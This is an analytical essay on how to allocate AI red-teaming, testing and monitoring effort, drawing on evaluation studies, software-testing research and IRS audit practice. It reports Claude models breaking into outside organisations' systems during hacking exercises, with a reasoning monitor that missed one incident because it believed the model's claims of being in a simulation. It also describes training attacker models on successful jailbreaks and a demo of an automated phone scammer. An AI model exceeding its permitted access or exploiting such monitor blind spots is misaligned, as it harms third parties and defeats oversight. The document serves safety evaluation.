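In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared six ways of dividing trials among 70 airline scenarios, 50 from the public benchmark τ-bench and 20 of their own. They recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 for each scenario, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. In 24 scenarios, the agent never failed.

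A scenario's impact score is 5 if it calls for an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and also needs payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 if the customer only wants information. A policy's total score is the sum of the impact scores of the failures it finds.

Whenever a policy chose a scenario, the experiment drew the next recorded result from a shuffled list instead of running a new trial. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury repeated this 30 times, reshuffling the results each time but using the same order for every policy. The table gives each policy's average score as a percentage of the best possible score, which comes from choosing the worst recorded failures with hindsight.

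| Policy | How it chooses a scenario | 50 trials | 100 | 300 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Each in turn | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Random | Any with trials left | 23.9 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Failure rate | Highest failure rate so far, with one choice in ten at random | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Risk-aware | Same, but failure rate times impact | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson | The steps above | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
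| Thompson with context | Same, plus predictions for untested scenarios | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

With 50 trials, the best adaptive policy scored about three and a half times as high as even allocation. It found about 44 failures, compared with 22 for even allocation, and the average impact of a failure was 4.9 rather than 2.9. Even allocation used 34% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, while the adaptive policy used 2.8%.

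Most of the gain came from returning to scenarios that had already failed. The failure-rate policy, which ignores impact, scored 66.5%. Using impact scores raised this to 82.1%, and the most elaborate policy added only four more points. That policy uses 17 facts about each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict failures in untested scenarios. The predictions made a clear difference only up to 100 trials, after which there were enough test results without them.

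At 300 trials, Thompson sampling did noticeably better than the simpler risk-aware rule. As results accumulate, the numbers drawn in Thompson sampling vary less, while the simpler rule continues to make one choice in ten at random.

The advantage over even allocation shrinks at large budgets. Even allocation reached 81% at 700 trials, and at 824 the policies would have to tie because each would have used every recorded trial. The shrinking advantage is partly an effect of the replay method. In live testing, a team can rerun a failing scenario as often as its budget allows, so an adaptive tester could keep adding to this score.

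### Repeated failures and rare failures

The score counts a scenario again each time it fails. Fifty trials of even allocation cover 50 different scenarios, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. The adaptive policy's 44 failures could have come from as few as three, since no scenario had more than 17 recorded trials. A few repeats help engineers confirm a fault and see how it varies, but a fifteenth repeat adds little. If the aim is to find distinct weaknesses, even allocation may have done much better than its 25% suggests, and possibly better than the adaptive policy. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury caution that more failures need not mean more varied ones.

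A team could fix this by scoring only the first failure in each scenario, or by dropping the scenario after that failure. The procedure in *More Bang for the Buck* dropped problems once they were solved and favoured breadth.

The airline agent also failed often, in about 350 of the 824 trials. A well-defended model fails serious misuse tests much less often. If every scenario failed 1% of the time, a team that ran 50 trials would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, Thompson sampling would make the team less likely to return to a scenario after each clean result, so the team would spread its trials across untested scenarios, starting with those that had high impact scores. When failures are this rare, directed testing becomes much more like even coverage, at least among scenarios of equal impact.

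Another reason for caution is that the scenarios involve ordinary customers, so a failure is a mistake by the agent rather than help for someone who wants to cause harm. The list of scenarios is also fixed, whereas red-teamers spend much of their time inventing new attacks. All 30 replays use the same 824 results, so the small differences between them don't show how the method would work with another model or kind of task.

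The impact scores are also used both to set the policy and to evaluate it, so if someone scores a dangerous scenario too low, it will get too few trials and the policy will still score well. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn of this and advise teams to treat a scenario with few trials as unexamined, not as safe. They also recommend a separate budget for estimating how often failures occur.

The experiment is good evidence for directed testing when failures are common and their seriousness is known. Those conditions roughly hold for a team that checks a customer-service agent after each update, but not for a team looking for a first serious failure on biological weapons.

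### The weakest category and the most harmful one

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to whole categories of risk. The system, built at Microsoft Research, uses one language model to write attacks and another to judge the target model's answers. It tests each category once, then runs more tests in categories where the target has failed. It also returns regularly to cases from published benchmarks and instructs the attacking model to vary the language, setting and role so that the attacks don't all become copies of the first success.

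In one run of 99 rounds over 12 categories, the target passed the first 12 tests and failed the 13th, which was in cascading hallucination, a category where a model accepts a falsehood and builds on it. Of the 87 tests after the first 12, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories. An even split would have given them about 15.

Under Thompson sampling, a single failure can quickly raise a category's chance of being tested next. If 12 categories have each passed one test, each has an 8.3% chance. If one of them then fails its second test, its chance rises to about 19%.

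The draw for each category uses only the number of tests and failures. The judge also scores how severe each failure is, but the system uses that score to rank findings for review and to inform the attacking model. The categories with the highest failure rates can therefore receive most of the budget even if their failures are trivial. This could happen in practice because the 12 categories include refusing harmless requests and making false claims about who built the model. When Zhang and colleagues started from benchmarks of harmful requests, both categories had high failure rates, while susceptibility to jailbreaks had one of the lowest.

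Multiplying by impact, as in the airline experiment, would help, but the result depends heavily on the impact scale. Suppose a model wrongly refuses harmless requests in 40% of tests, each such failure has an impact of 1, and the model hasn't yet failed any test on biological weapons. The impact assigned to a biological weapons failure strongly affects how many clean tests it takes before the average score for biological weapons falls below the score for wrongful refusals.

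| Impact score for biological weapons | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11 |
| 100 | About 250 |
| 1,000 | About 2,500 |

If the team rates harm on a scale from 1 to 5, it moves on from biological attacks after an afternoon's work, although such an attack is obviously more than five times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. With a more realistic scale, the team could spend its whole budget on one category before testing any others. Adaptive testing improves the estimate of how often a model fails, but the team still has to judge how much harm a failure would do, and a tenfold error in that judgement changes the number of tests about tenfold.

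Zhang and colleagues also compared their system with a simpler method that sends the benchmark prompts unchanged. Their system produced a higher failure rate for every target model that had a baseline. But it rewrote the prompts as well as choosing the categories, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from directing the tests. A fairer test would have used prompts rewritten in the same way but divided evenly among categories.

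The quality of the attacks may have mattered more. In 49 runs against one target, Kimi K2.6, the choice of attacking model explained 74% of the variation in failure rates. The average rate was 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the attacks and 58% when GPT-5.5 did. Each combination of attacker and judge ran only once, so these figures are rough. Still, a team might gain more from using a better attacker than from dividing its tests better.

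### Success rate and variety

The airline study's problem with repeated failures has a partial solution, which is to measure variety as well as success. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, gave an attacking model written descriptions of 14 categories of harmful content, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons, and had it write thousands of attacks for each. They count an attack as successful only if all five of the target's answers break the policy. Besides the success rate, they use three measures:

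- **Coverage** is the share of categories in which more than 10% of attempts succeed, after removing attacks whose wording is too similar.
- **Diversity** is the number of different topics among up to 1,000 successful attacks in a category, averaged over the categories.
- **Fidelity** is how closely the attacks resemble what real users write.

The measures can conflict, because the easiest way to raise the success rate is to keep using attacks that already work. Hu and colleagues showed this by training the attacking model on its own successful attacks against Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model. In one version, they first removed near-duplicates from the training examples.

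| Attacking model | Success rate | Categories covered | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 9 of 14 | 196 |
| Trained on successful attacks | 56.2% | 13 of 14 | 182 |
| Trained with near-duplicates removed | 52.5% | 12 of 14 | 346 |

Training on successful attacks more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced the variety of topics. Removing near-duplicates lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points and eliminated one category, but nearly doubled the number of topics. That is probably worthwhile for a team that wants examples for repairing a model. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting training data, and fidelity when estimating how often a live product breaks its rules.

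Their coverage measure has weaknesses as a guide to safety. It gives defamation the same weight as weapons, and it counts a category as uncovered if 9% of attempts succeed, even though that means 900 successful attacks in 10,000 attempts. In a category such as biological weapons, even one reliable attack could be serious.

They also found that concentrated practice can make an attacker better at categories it hasn't practised, up to a point. They trained the attacking model only on the nine categories where its attacks already worked, then tried it on the other five. Success rates rose two- to fourfold in both groups. With more than about 3,000 examples per category, however, results on the other five got worse, apparently because the model had learned tricks specific to the nine. This transfer between categories complicates the comparison between concentrated and even testing, because most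 allocation models, including the forty-week example, assume that work in one category does nothing for the others.

### Partition testing and random testing

Software testers argued over a similar choice in the 1980s and 1990s. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tries some from each group. In random testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the whole set. Most people expected partition testing to be much better because it uses what the tester knows about the program.

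*STADS* (2018) traces the dispute to Duran and Ntafos, who found that partition testing did only slightly better than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions and got much the same result. They explain that dividing inputs into groups helps only if the inputs in each group tend to fail or succeed together. If a group contains a few failures among many successes, a tester who tries only one or two inputs can easily miss the failures. A perfect set of groups always exists, but the tester would have to know where the faults are to define it. Hamlet and Taylor compare defining the groups after finding a fault to shooting an arrow and then painting a target around it.

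Directed testing can do worse than random testing. Suppose a model can receive 1,000 different requests, 900 in category A and 100 in category B. A red team has ten tests and suspects that the model fails more often in B, so it runs eight of them there. The table shows the team's chance of finding at least one failure if the model fails on 10% of requests in one category and 1% in the other.

| Ten tests | A is the weak category | B is the weak category |
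|---|---|---|
| Directed at B (2 on A, 8 on B) | 25.3% | 57.8% |
| Even by category (5 and 5) | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| In proportion to size (9 and 1) | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| Random over all requests | 61.5% | 17.5% |

If the team is right to suspect that B is the weaker category, directed testing is more than three times as likely as random testing to find a failure, but if the team is wrong, directed testing does worse than every other method. Covering the categories evenly gives the same result in both cases, and the team should prefer it unless they are at least 57% sure that B is weaker. An adaptive tester could recover from a bad first guess, but would have few failures to learn from in only ten tests.

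Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied when such reversals occur. The result depends on each group's failure rate and how the tester divides the tests. Allocating tests in proportion to group size is the cautious choice, because it is never worse than random testing at finding at least one failure. But as the table shows, it is hardly any better, and it would do little to find a rare failure in a small category.

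These comparisons take the failure rates as fixed, although no tester knows them in advance. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated them as uncertain and found that this favours partition testing. With k groups, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure. Suppose each of four categories has an independent 1% chance of being completely undefended, and nearly all requests belong to one of them. Four random tests will probably all land in that category, so they have about a 1% chance of finding an undefended category, while one test in each category has a 3.9% chance.

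This is a better argument for even coverage by category than the usual appeal to fairness. It applies when a whole category may have been forgotten, because a single test would then reveal the problem. It applies much less to a category where the model refuses ordinary requests but complies after weeks of skilled work.

Hamlet and Taylor also identify cases where concentration makes sense. Partition testing does well when the tester groups inputs narrowly around expected failures and those failures are fairly likely. They make an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that random testing misses them and users discover them too late. A tester can look for these by working backwards from the disaster to the inputs that could cause it. But after engineers have fixed the faults found this way, passing the same tests again is little evidence that the program is safe. Similarly,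 passing a test of last year's jailbreaks is little evidence that an AI model is safe if its developers have already fixed those jailbreaks.

Most studies in this literature measure a testing method by its chance of finding at least one failure, which treats all failures alike. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, instead judge a method by how reliable the program is after testing and repair. Suppose one fault affects one request in 100 and another affects one in 100,000. Finding either counts as a success by the usual measure, but fixing the more common one improves reliability a thousand times as much. For misuse, a developer would also have to weigh the harm each fault could cause, and the rarer fault could matter more if it gave help with a weapon.

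Directed testing also takes time to plan. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* shows that systematic testing becomes less efficient than random testing once the analysis behind each test takes long enough. If a random attack takes a minute and a carefully designed one takes an hour, the designed attack must be about 60 times as likely to succeed to be as efficient. A virologist's attack on a biology safeguard may well reach that ratio, because random prompts would almost never contain the right science, but a specialist's attempt to make a chatbot tell a rude joke probably would not.

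### Realistic attackers and open-ended exploration

A red team often gets its first idea of where to look from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends building profiles of attackers from intelligence reports and system records, and updating them often. It criticises jailbreak research that ignores easier ways of getting the same material, such as a web search. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, also want researchers to concentrate on what real attackers might do. They would prioritise clear product safety rules over abstract social biases, which is in tension with the advice in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* to test across many groups and settings.

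Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft start with the harm a system could cause and work backwards to the ways an attacker might bring it about. This helps the team decide which tests to skip. For example, a small model may be unable to read instructions encoded in base64, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, because real attackers tend to use them even when researchers have invented cleverer ones.

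The gain from this approach can be large. Suppose a team expects, based on past records, that 90% of attacks will use one of ten familiar methods and the other 10% will be spread over a thousand unfamiliar ones. A test of a familiar method covers 9% of expected attacks, while a test of an unfamiliar one covers 0.01%. An attack by an unfamiliar method would have to do 900 times as much harm for the two tests to be equally useful. But once the team has tested the ten familiar methods and engineers have fixed the failures, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the thousand unfamiliar ones.

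Threat models are weakest when a model can do something new, since nobody has yet been caught misusing it that way. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an exploratory test of whether a leading model could run a telephone scam without human help. They persuaded the model to accept the task, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, producing a working demonstration of an automated scammer. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* also leaves room for speculative threat models and tests aimed at rare failures, so the two approaches are less opposed than they first appear.

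*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, examined six public exercises and found that open-ended red-teaming often lacks the variety that is usually the argument for it. Developers had set broad goals to encourage varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. More difficult areas may have gone untested. Subject-matter experts, who had more time, chose different risks and explored them in more depth.

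Leaving testers free to choose what they test is therefore not a way to get even coverage. They can end up concentrating on easy failures, just as an adaptive program does when it counts every failure alike. But nobody has planned this concentration, and there may be no record of what the testers skipped. A team that wants broad exploration has to assign the difficult areas to particular people and give them enough time to get past the first refusals.

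## Why some effort is kept for categories ranked low

The main argument for minimum coverage is that a category nobody examines keeps its low rank whether or not it is safe. A developer learns which categories are dangerous mostly by examining them, so if it concentrates on the ones it ranks highest, it gathers almost no evidence about the rest.

### How a ranking confirms itself

Suppose reviewers read 100 conversations a week about fraud and unlawful surveillance, and the model gives harmful help in 5% of the conversations in each category. In the first week, they read 50 from each and find four failures in fraud and one in surveillance. With equal failure rates and equal samples, five failures would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time by chance.

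The manager now divides the reviews in proportion to the failures found, giving 80 to fraud and 20 to surveillance. If 5% of the cases in each category are failures, the reviewers will on average find four in fraud and one in surveillance, as the manager expected. The split began with a chance result in the first week, but it persists because each later week seems to confirm it.

The manager could avoid this mistake by comparing failures per review, which would be about 5% in both categories. But a category with no reviews has no failure rate to compare, and one with very few can easily look safe. If a category has a 5% failure rate, five reviews will turn up no failures 77% of the time.

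Suppose a new version of the model raises the failure rate in surveillance to 20%. With 20 reviews a week, the reviewers will find about four failures there, as many as in fraud, and the manager will have a reason to move effort there. The manager would not see the change if surveillance got no reviews. Thompson sampling avoids part of this problem because it treats an untested scenario as uncertain instead of safe.

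A program at the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), scores claims for refundable tax credits to help choose which to audit. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had not updated some of these scores since 2001. The IRS judged the program mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that don't change the tax bill. That rate covers only the returns the program selected, so it can look good while worse returns go unaudited.

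### A simulation of risk reports

The problem gets worse if people stop reporting things that nobody follows up. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisory body with the capacity for about half the work created by the AI risk reports it receives. In an average month, it gets 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and 5 from experts.

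Each report has a cost to handle, a potential damage, and an accessibility between 0 and 1 that measures how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. The priority score is ln(1 + accessibility × damage). The logarithm keeps extreme reports from dominating. With an accessibility of 0.5, a report with a damage of 10,000 scores only about twice as high as one with a damage of 100.

Cebrian and colleagues ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to set the supervisor's capacity. The last column below divides average damage by average cost.

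| Policy | Average damage of handled reports | Average cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority, adjusted for diversity of risks | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

Adjusting for diversity lowered the average damage of handled reports by 18%. But the highest-priority reports also took more work, so a supervisor who chose them could handle fewer. Per unit of work, the gap is only about 5%. That gap may be due to chance, because average damage differed by 13% between random choice and first come, first served, which both ignore damage and so should do about equally well.

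Both priority policies do much better mainly because of the assumed distributions. Cebrian and colleagues made the average expert report at least ten times as damaging as the average user report, with a few enormous cases. They also let the supervisor see each report's damage without error, which removes the main reason to doubt a ranking. Any policy that considers damage will do well under those conditions.

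Ranking did not narrow the range of risks the supervisor dealt with. Under first come, first served, the supervisor mostly handled privacy and misinformation, because users report these most often. Both priority policies spread the work more evenly across types of risk. This result also depends on the set-up, in which only experts report problems such as AI alignment, and experts never report privacy or bias.

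Cebrian and colleagues then let each source's willingness to report change over time. It rises if the supervisor handles more of the source's reports than the source expected, and falls if the supervisor handles fewer. Suppose every source expects the supervisor to handle half its reports, and its willingness changes each month by a fifth of the gap between the percentage handled and the percentage expected. If the supervisor handles 30% of users' reports, their willingness falls by 4% a month and reaches the model's lower limit, half the starting level, in about a year and a half. If it handles 80% of experts' reports, their willingness rises by 6% a month and reaches the upper limit, one and a half times the starting level, in seven months.

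Each type of risk also changes in frequency, falling when the supervisor handles reports about it and rising by a fixed amount every month. In this version, experts reported more and the other two groups reported less. Security and alignment problems became rarer, while content moderation and user experience problems returned.

Neglected risks return in this simulation almost by design, since the equations make every risk grow back unless the supervisor keeps acting on it. The more useful result is that ordinary users, the only group that reports content moderation and user experience problems in the simulation, reported less while those problems grew. A supervisor who judged by the number of reports could conclude that the neglect had done no harm. Cebrian and colleagues assume that reporters lose interest in this way and don't measure whether real ones do.

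They also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, 152,296 of which a classifier had flagged as toxic. This test used real conversations instead of invented reports, but it still lacked real measurements of harm. They set damage at 500 times the highest toxicity score, so a polite request for help with a poison could score lower than a string of insults. Accessibility depended on the number of turns in the conversation.

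The WildChat test compared only priority with first come, first served. Priority dealt with the high-scoring conversations earlier, but this was guaranteed because the same scores set both the order and the measure of success. Damage could not exceed 500, so the data had none of the rare, enormous cases that shaped the simulation. The test shows that the procedure runs on real records, but it provides no evidence about the diversity policy or discouraged reporters.

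### What repeated testing can guarantee

Under certain conditions, a team that keeps testing every category will eventually find every failure. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove this for a fixed list of N attacks in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. The proof assumes that testers have at least a chance e of discovering any particular working attack in each round, that engineers repair every discovered attack before the next round, and that later updates never undo a repair.

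A particular attack survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)ᵗ, so the chance that any of the N attacks survives is at most N(1 − e)ᵗ. Summing this bound over all rounds shows that the expected time to repair everything is at most N/e rounds.

For 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, the expected time to find them all is at most about 790 rounds. This limit comes from capping N(1 − e)ᵗ, an upper bound on the probability that any attack is still undiscovered after t rounds, at 1. Without the cap, the limit is N/e, or 100,000 rounds, which is far too pessimistic because N(1 − e)ᵗ is greater than 1 in the early rounds. After 1,152 rounds, the chance that testers have found all the attacks is at least 99%.

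The guarantee depends on the attack that testers are least likely to find. Suppose they have a 10% chance per round of finding each of 999 attacks, but only a 0.1% chance of finding one more because its category gets little attention. On average, they will find all 999 in about 70 rounds, but the last one will take 1,000. If nobody tests its category, it will never be found, however much work goes into the other categories.

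A team can give a category less and less attention and still be sure of eventually finding a failure there, but only if attention falls slowly enough. Suppose the chance of finding the failure is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance that the team still hasn't found it after 100 rounds is about 1%, and this keeps falling towards zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the team will never find it, however many rounds it runs. Majumdar and Chavan warn that an organisation can have a method that can find an attack and use it too rarely to benefit. An adaptive tester that returns to a category less often after every clean result could make this mistake.

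The list of attacks may also grow. New features and longer conversations make new attacks possible, so there may always be some left to repair, even if the team eventually repairs each one. If 10 new attacks become possible every month, and testers have a 20% chance each month of finding any attack that is still open, the number of open attacks will settle at around 50. Each lasts five months on average, but an attacker can always find some that work. Doubling the testers' monthly chance to 40% would halve the number of open attacks to 25.

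Testing and repair go much faster when each repair covers many related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan compare repairing one attack at a time with repairing a whole family, when testers draw one attack at random in each round. Repairing 1,000 attacks one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and a single repair fixes a family, it takes about 29 rounds. A small minimum budget could therefore be enough for a low-ranked category whose failures share a cause.

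The assumption that repairs last is probably the hardest to meet. Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can weaken a model's existing protections. They suggest keeping every confirmed attack as a permanent test for later updates, along with harmless requests the model should still answer, so that a developer cannot pass the tests by blocking everything.

### Discovery, repair and deterrence

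A developer need not find every attack if attackers stop looking for them. Majumdar and Chavan also model a race in which an attacker and a defender search for the same weakness. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits until the defender repairs it. Write m for the rate at which the defender discovers weaknesses and μ for the rate at which it repairs them after a successful attack. The attacker stays away if

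m × μ ≥ v × r / c,

where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is how quickly each unit of the attacker's effort finds weaknesses, and c is the cost of that effort.

In the main example, v is 4 and r and c are both 1, so the product of the rates m and μ has to reach 4 to deter the attacker. If both rates are 1, the attacker wins the race half the time, and the defender can reach 4 by doubling both rates or quadrupling either one.

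Fast repair can therefore replace some testing, but not all of it. If the developer rarely examines a category and m is only 0.1, repair has to be 40 times as fast as in the example. As m approaches zero, the required speed grows without limit, because an attacker can find the weakness with very little effort when no one else is looking for it.

Complete deterrence may still cost too much. In the same example, if a successful attack does 8 units of harm per unit of time, complete deterrence is worth buying only if a unit of discovery speed costs at most 1 or a unit of repair speed costs at most 0.25. If they cost 1.5 and 2 respectively, the defender does best to buy a little of both and accept that a third of attacks succeed. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

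This model assumes that harm grows with the time until repair, an assumption that fits a stolen account better than a released virus. If the damage in a low-ranked category is easy to stop, a developer could reasonably test little and respond quickly to incidents. That plan would fail if an irreversible harm had been ranked low by mistake, because the first report would come after the damage was done.

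### What random tax audits buy

The IRS has audited a random sample of taxpayers alongside its risk-based audits since at least 2001. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe both kinds of audit in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Most audits go to returns whose filers seem likely to owe more tax. For the random sample, the IRS divides taxpayers into groups by income and tax credits, draws returns at random from each group, and checks them almost line by line.

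The research audits help the IRS estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between what people owe and what they pay. They can also reveal new kinds of underpayment, and they supply the data for one of the scoring systems used to select returns for ordinary audits. That system does not use the results of ordinary audits, so its past selections do not affect its later rankings.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested other ways of combining the two aims. They treated the research sample from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each policy to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Every policy began with two years of random audits. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

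| Policy | Extra tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draws weighted towards risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

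Choosing 10% of the audits at random cut the average error by more than half and reduced the extra tax collected by about 5%. Even that loss is uncertain, because the ranges for the three risk-based policies overlap. The third policy sorts returns into groups by predicted risk and draws from every group, more often from the riskier ones. It weights each result by the return's chance of selection, much as the earlier example scaled up failures in biology, cyber and fraud. This nearly eliminates the average error, but any single estimate can be far off.

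Random audits in this experiment gave better knowledge of the returns nobody had audited, but did not bring in more money. The policy of always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment did well partly because its predictions were imperfect and the population changed from year to year, so the audits still covered varied returns. It also started with two years of random data. A developer that has tested only its top categories lacks such data and may do worse.

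A random sample is only as informative as the examination of each case. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the IRS believes its research auditors miss nearly half of all underreporting by individuals. The audits indicated a gap of $145 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS raised to $278 billion after estimating what its best auditors would have found. In a pilot with very rich taxpayers, specialists generally identified different possible problems than ordinary auditors did in the same returns. Similarly, a general reviewer who reads a random sample of chemistry conversations may miss the dangerous ones.

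The IRS has also found it hard to protect the sample from budget cuts. It audited about 45,000 returns for the 2001 sample and around 13,000 a year from 2007 to 2014, and expects to audit about 4,000 a year from now on. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples may make it harder to estimate what auditors miss, because the method generally requires each auditor to examine at least 15 returns with the same kind of income. Minimum coverage is easy to cut because cutting it makes information worse later but doesn't reduce revenue this year.

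### Anthropic's transcript searches

A targeted search can also fail by leaving out some relevant records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. No human attacker was involved, so this was not misuse in the usual sense, but looking for such cases raises the same problem of where to search.

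Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This was a reasonable place to start, and the company wanted to disclose its findings quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, an outside AI evaluation group that had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

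Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

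Supporters of concentration can point out that the original 141,000 transcripts, about 0.03% of the larger set, contained three of the four incidents, and that the wider search that followed found no other serious cases. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because it was preparing files for someone else. Without the wider search, Anthropic would have had little basis for saying that there were no more.

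The clean result is good evidence, though not proof. The first pass could have missed an incident that left no obvious sign of internet access, and the model that reviewed the rest might have misjudged some transcripts. Anthropic also tried a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning, and found that it would have missed the most worrying incident because it treated as true the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation.

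Before release, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution among the permitted targets and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. More runs of the existing tests would not have revealed this gap.

### How large the minimum should be

Critics can reply that minimum coverage costs a lot and finds little. In the IRS experiment, purely random audits found less than a third of the money that targeted ones did, and more than half found almost nothing. In the airline experiment, even allocation used a third of its first 50 trials on scenarios that never failed. Minimum coverage also burdens other people. An audit takes up an honest taxpayer's time, and a reviewer who reads randomly chosen conversations will mostly see the private business of innocent users.

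The downside of minimum coverage depends on its size. The earlier team with 40 weeks to divide among categories A, B, C and D did best by giving nothing to C and D. Suppose it instead guarantees each category some weeks and divides the rest as well as it can. The table shows the harm left if the team's ranking is right and the harm left if A and D should be swapped. The last column gives the chance of such a swap above which the guarantee lowers expected harm.

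| Weeks guaranteed to each category | Ranking right ($ million) | A and D swapped ($ million) | Worthwhile if the chance of a swap is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1 | 111.1 | – |
| 1 | 18.8 | 101.8 | 7% |
| 2 | 19.7 | 93.4 | 8% |
| 5 | 23.6 | 73.8 | 13% |
| 10 (even coverage) | 46.4 | 46.4 | 30% |

Guaranteeing each category at least two weeks adds 1.6 million dollars of harm if the ranking is right and prevents almost 18 million if A and D are swapped. Even coverage adds much more harm if the ranking is right. That is a good argument against even coverage for a team that mostly trusts its ranking, but a weak argument against a minimum of a week or two.

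These figures also leave out what the team learns. Suppose it faces the same four categories every year for five years, and two weeks of work on D in the first year would reveal that D is the dangerous one. The team could then correct its plan and prevent about 91 million dollars of harm in each of the next four years. The two-week minimum would be worthwhile if the chance of a swap was above about 2%, instead of 8%. If two weeks of work would not reveal the mistake, or if managers would ignore the result, the threshold remains 8%.

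The minimum should therefore be large enough to find failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a team needs 59 random tests if the model fails 5% of the time and 299 if it fails 1% of the time. Running 299 automated tests on each of 20 low-ranked categories takes about 6,000 tests, far fewer than the millions of attempts in public competitions. These tests would catch a category that the developer had forgotten to protect, but they would probably miss a weakness that only an expert could find.

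Experts do better to rotate through the low-ranked categories than to divide each quarter evenly among them. Suppose a team can spare 40 expert days each quarter for 20 such categories, and a serious attack takes ten days to develop. If every category gets two days, the experts will probably find nothing. If they instead spend ten days on each of four categories and move to another four the next quarter, they cover all 20 in 15 months. A fixed rotation is also safer here than drawing categories at random each quarter, which would leave each one with an 11% chance of going unexamined for two and a half years. Attackers don't see the red team's timetable, so the team gains little from being unpredictable.

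A percentage alone is a poor way to set the minimum. In the IRS experiment, 10% of the audits meant 60 a year, and estimates based only on those had a spread of 37%. One percent of a million automated tests is 10,000, which is plenty for many purposes. A large developer can therefore guarantee every category a useful number of automated tests with a small share of its computing budget. A small company with two specialists may have to leave some categories unexamined for a year and record that it did.

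## Monitoring live use: cheap checks on everything, costly checks on a few

Red-teamers must choose which categories to test, but a developer that monitors live use can partly avoid that choice. An inexpensive automatic check can cover all conversations evenly, whatever their topic, while a slower check or human reviewers concentrate on the small share it flags as suspicious. But serious misuse is rare, so even a low false-positive rate produces far more flags than people can read.

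### From ten million conversations to two hundred

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them seriously harmful, and its reviewers can read 1,000 a day. If they pick conversations at random, they will find one harmful conversation every 100 days on average.

Now the service adds an automatic check that flags 94% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. This produces 94 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen flags a day find about 0.9 harmful conversations, 94 times as many as before but still very few.

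A second, more careful check then runs only on the flagged conversations. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 85 true and 100 false flags remain. The reviewers can read all of them and have capacity for more than 800 other reviews.

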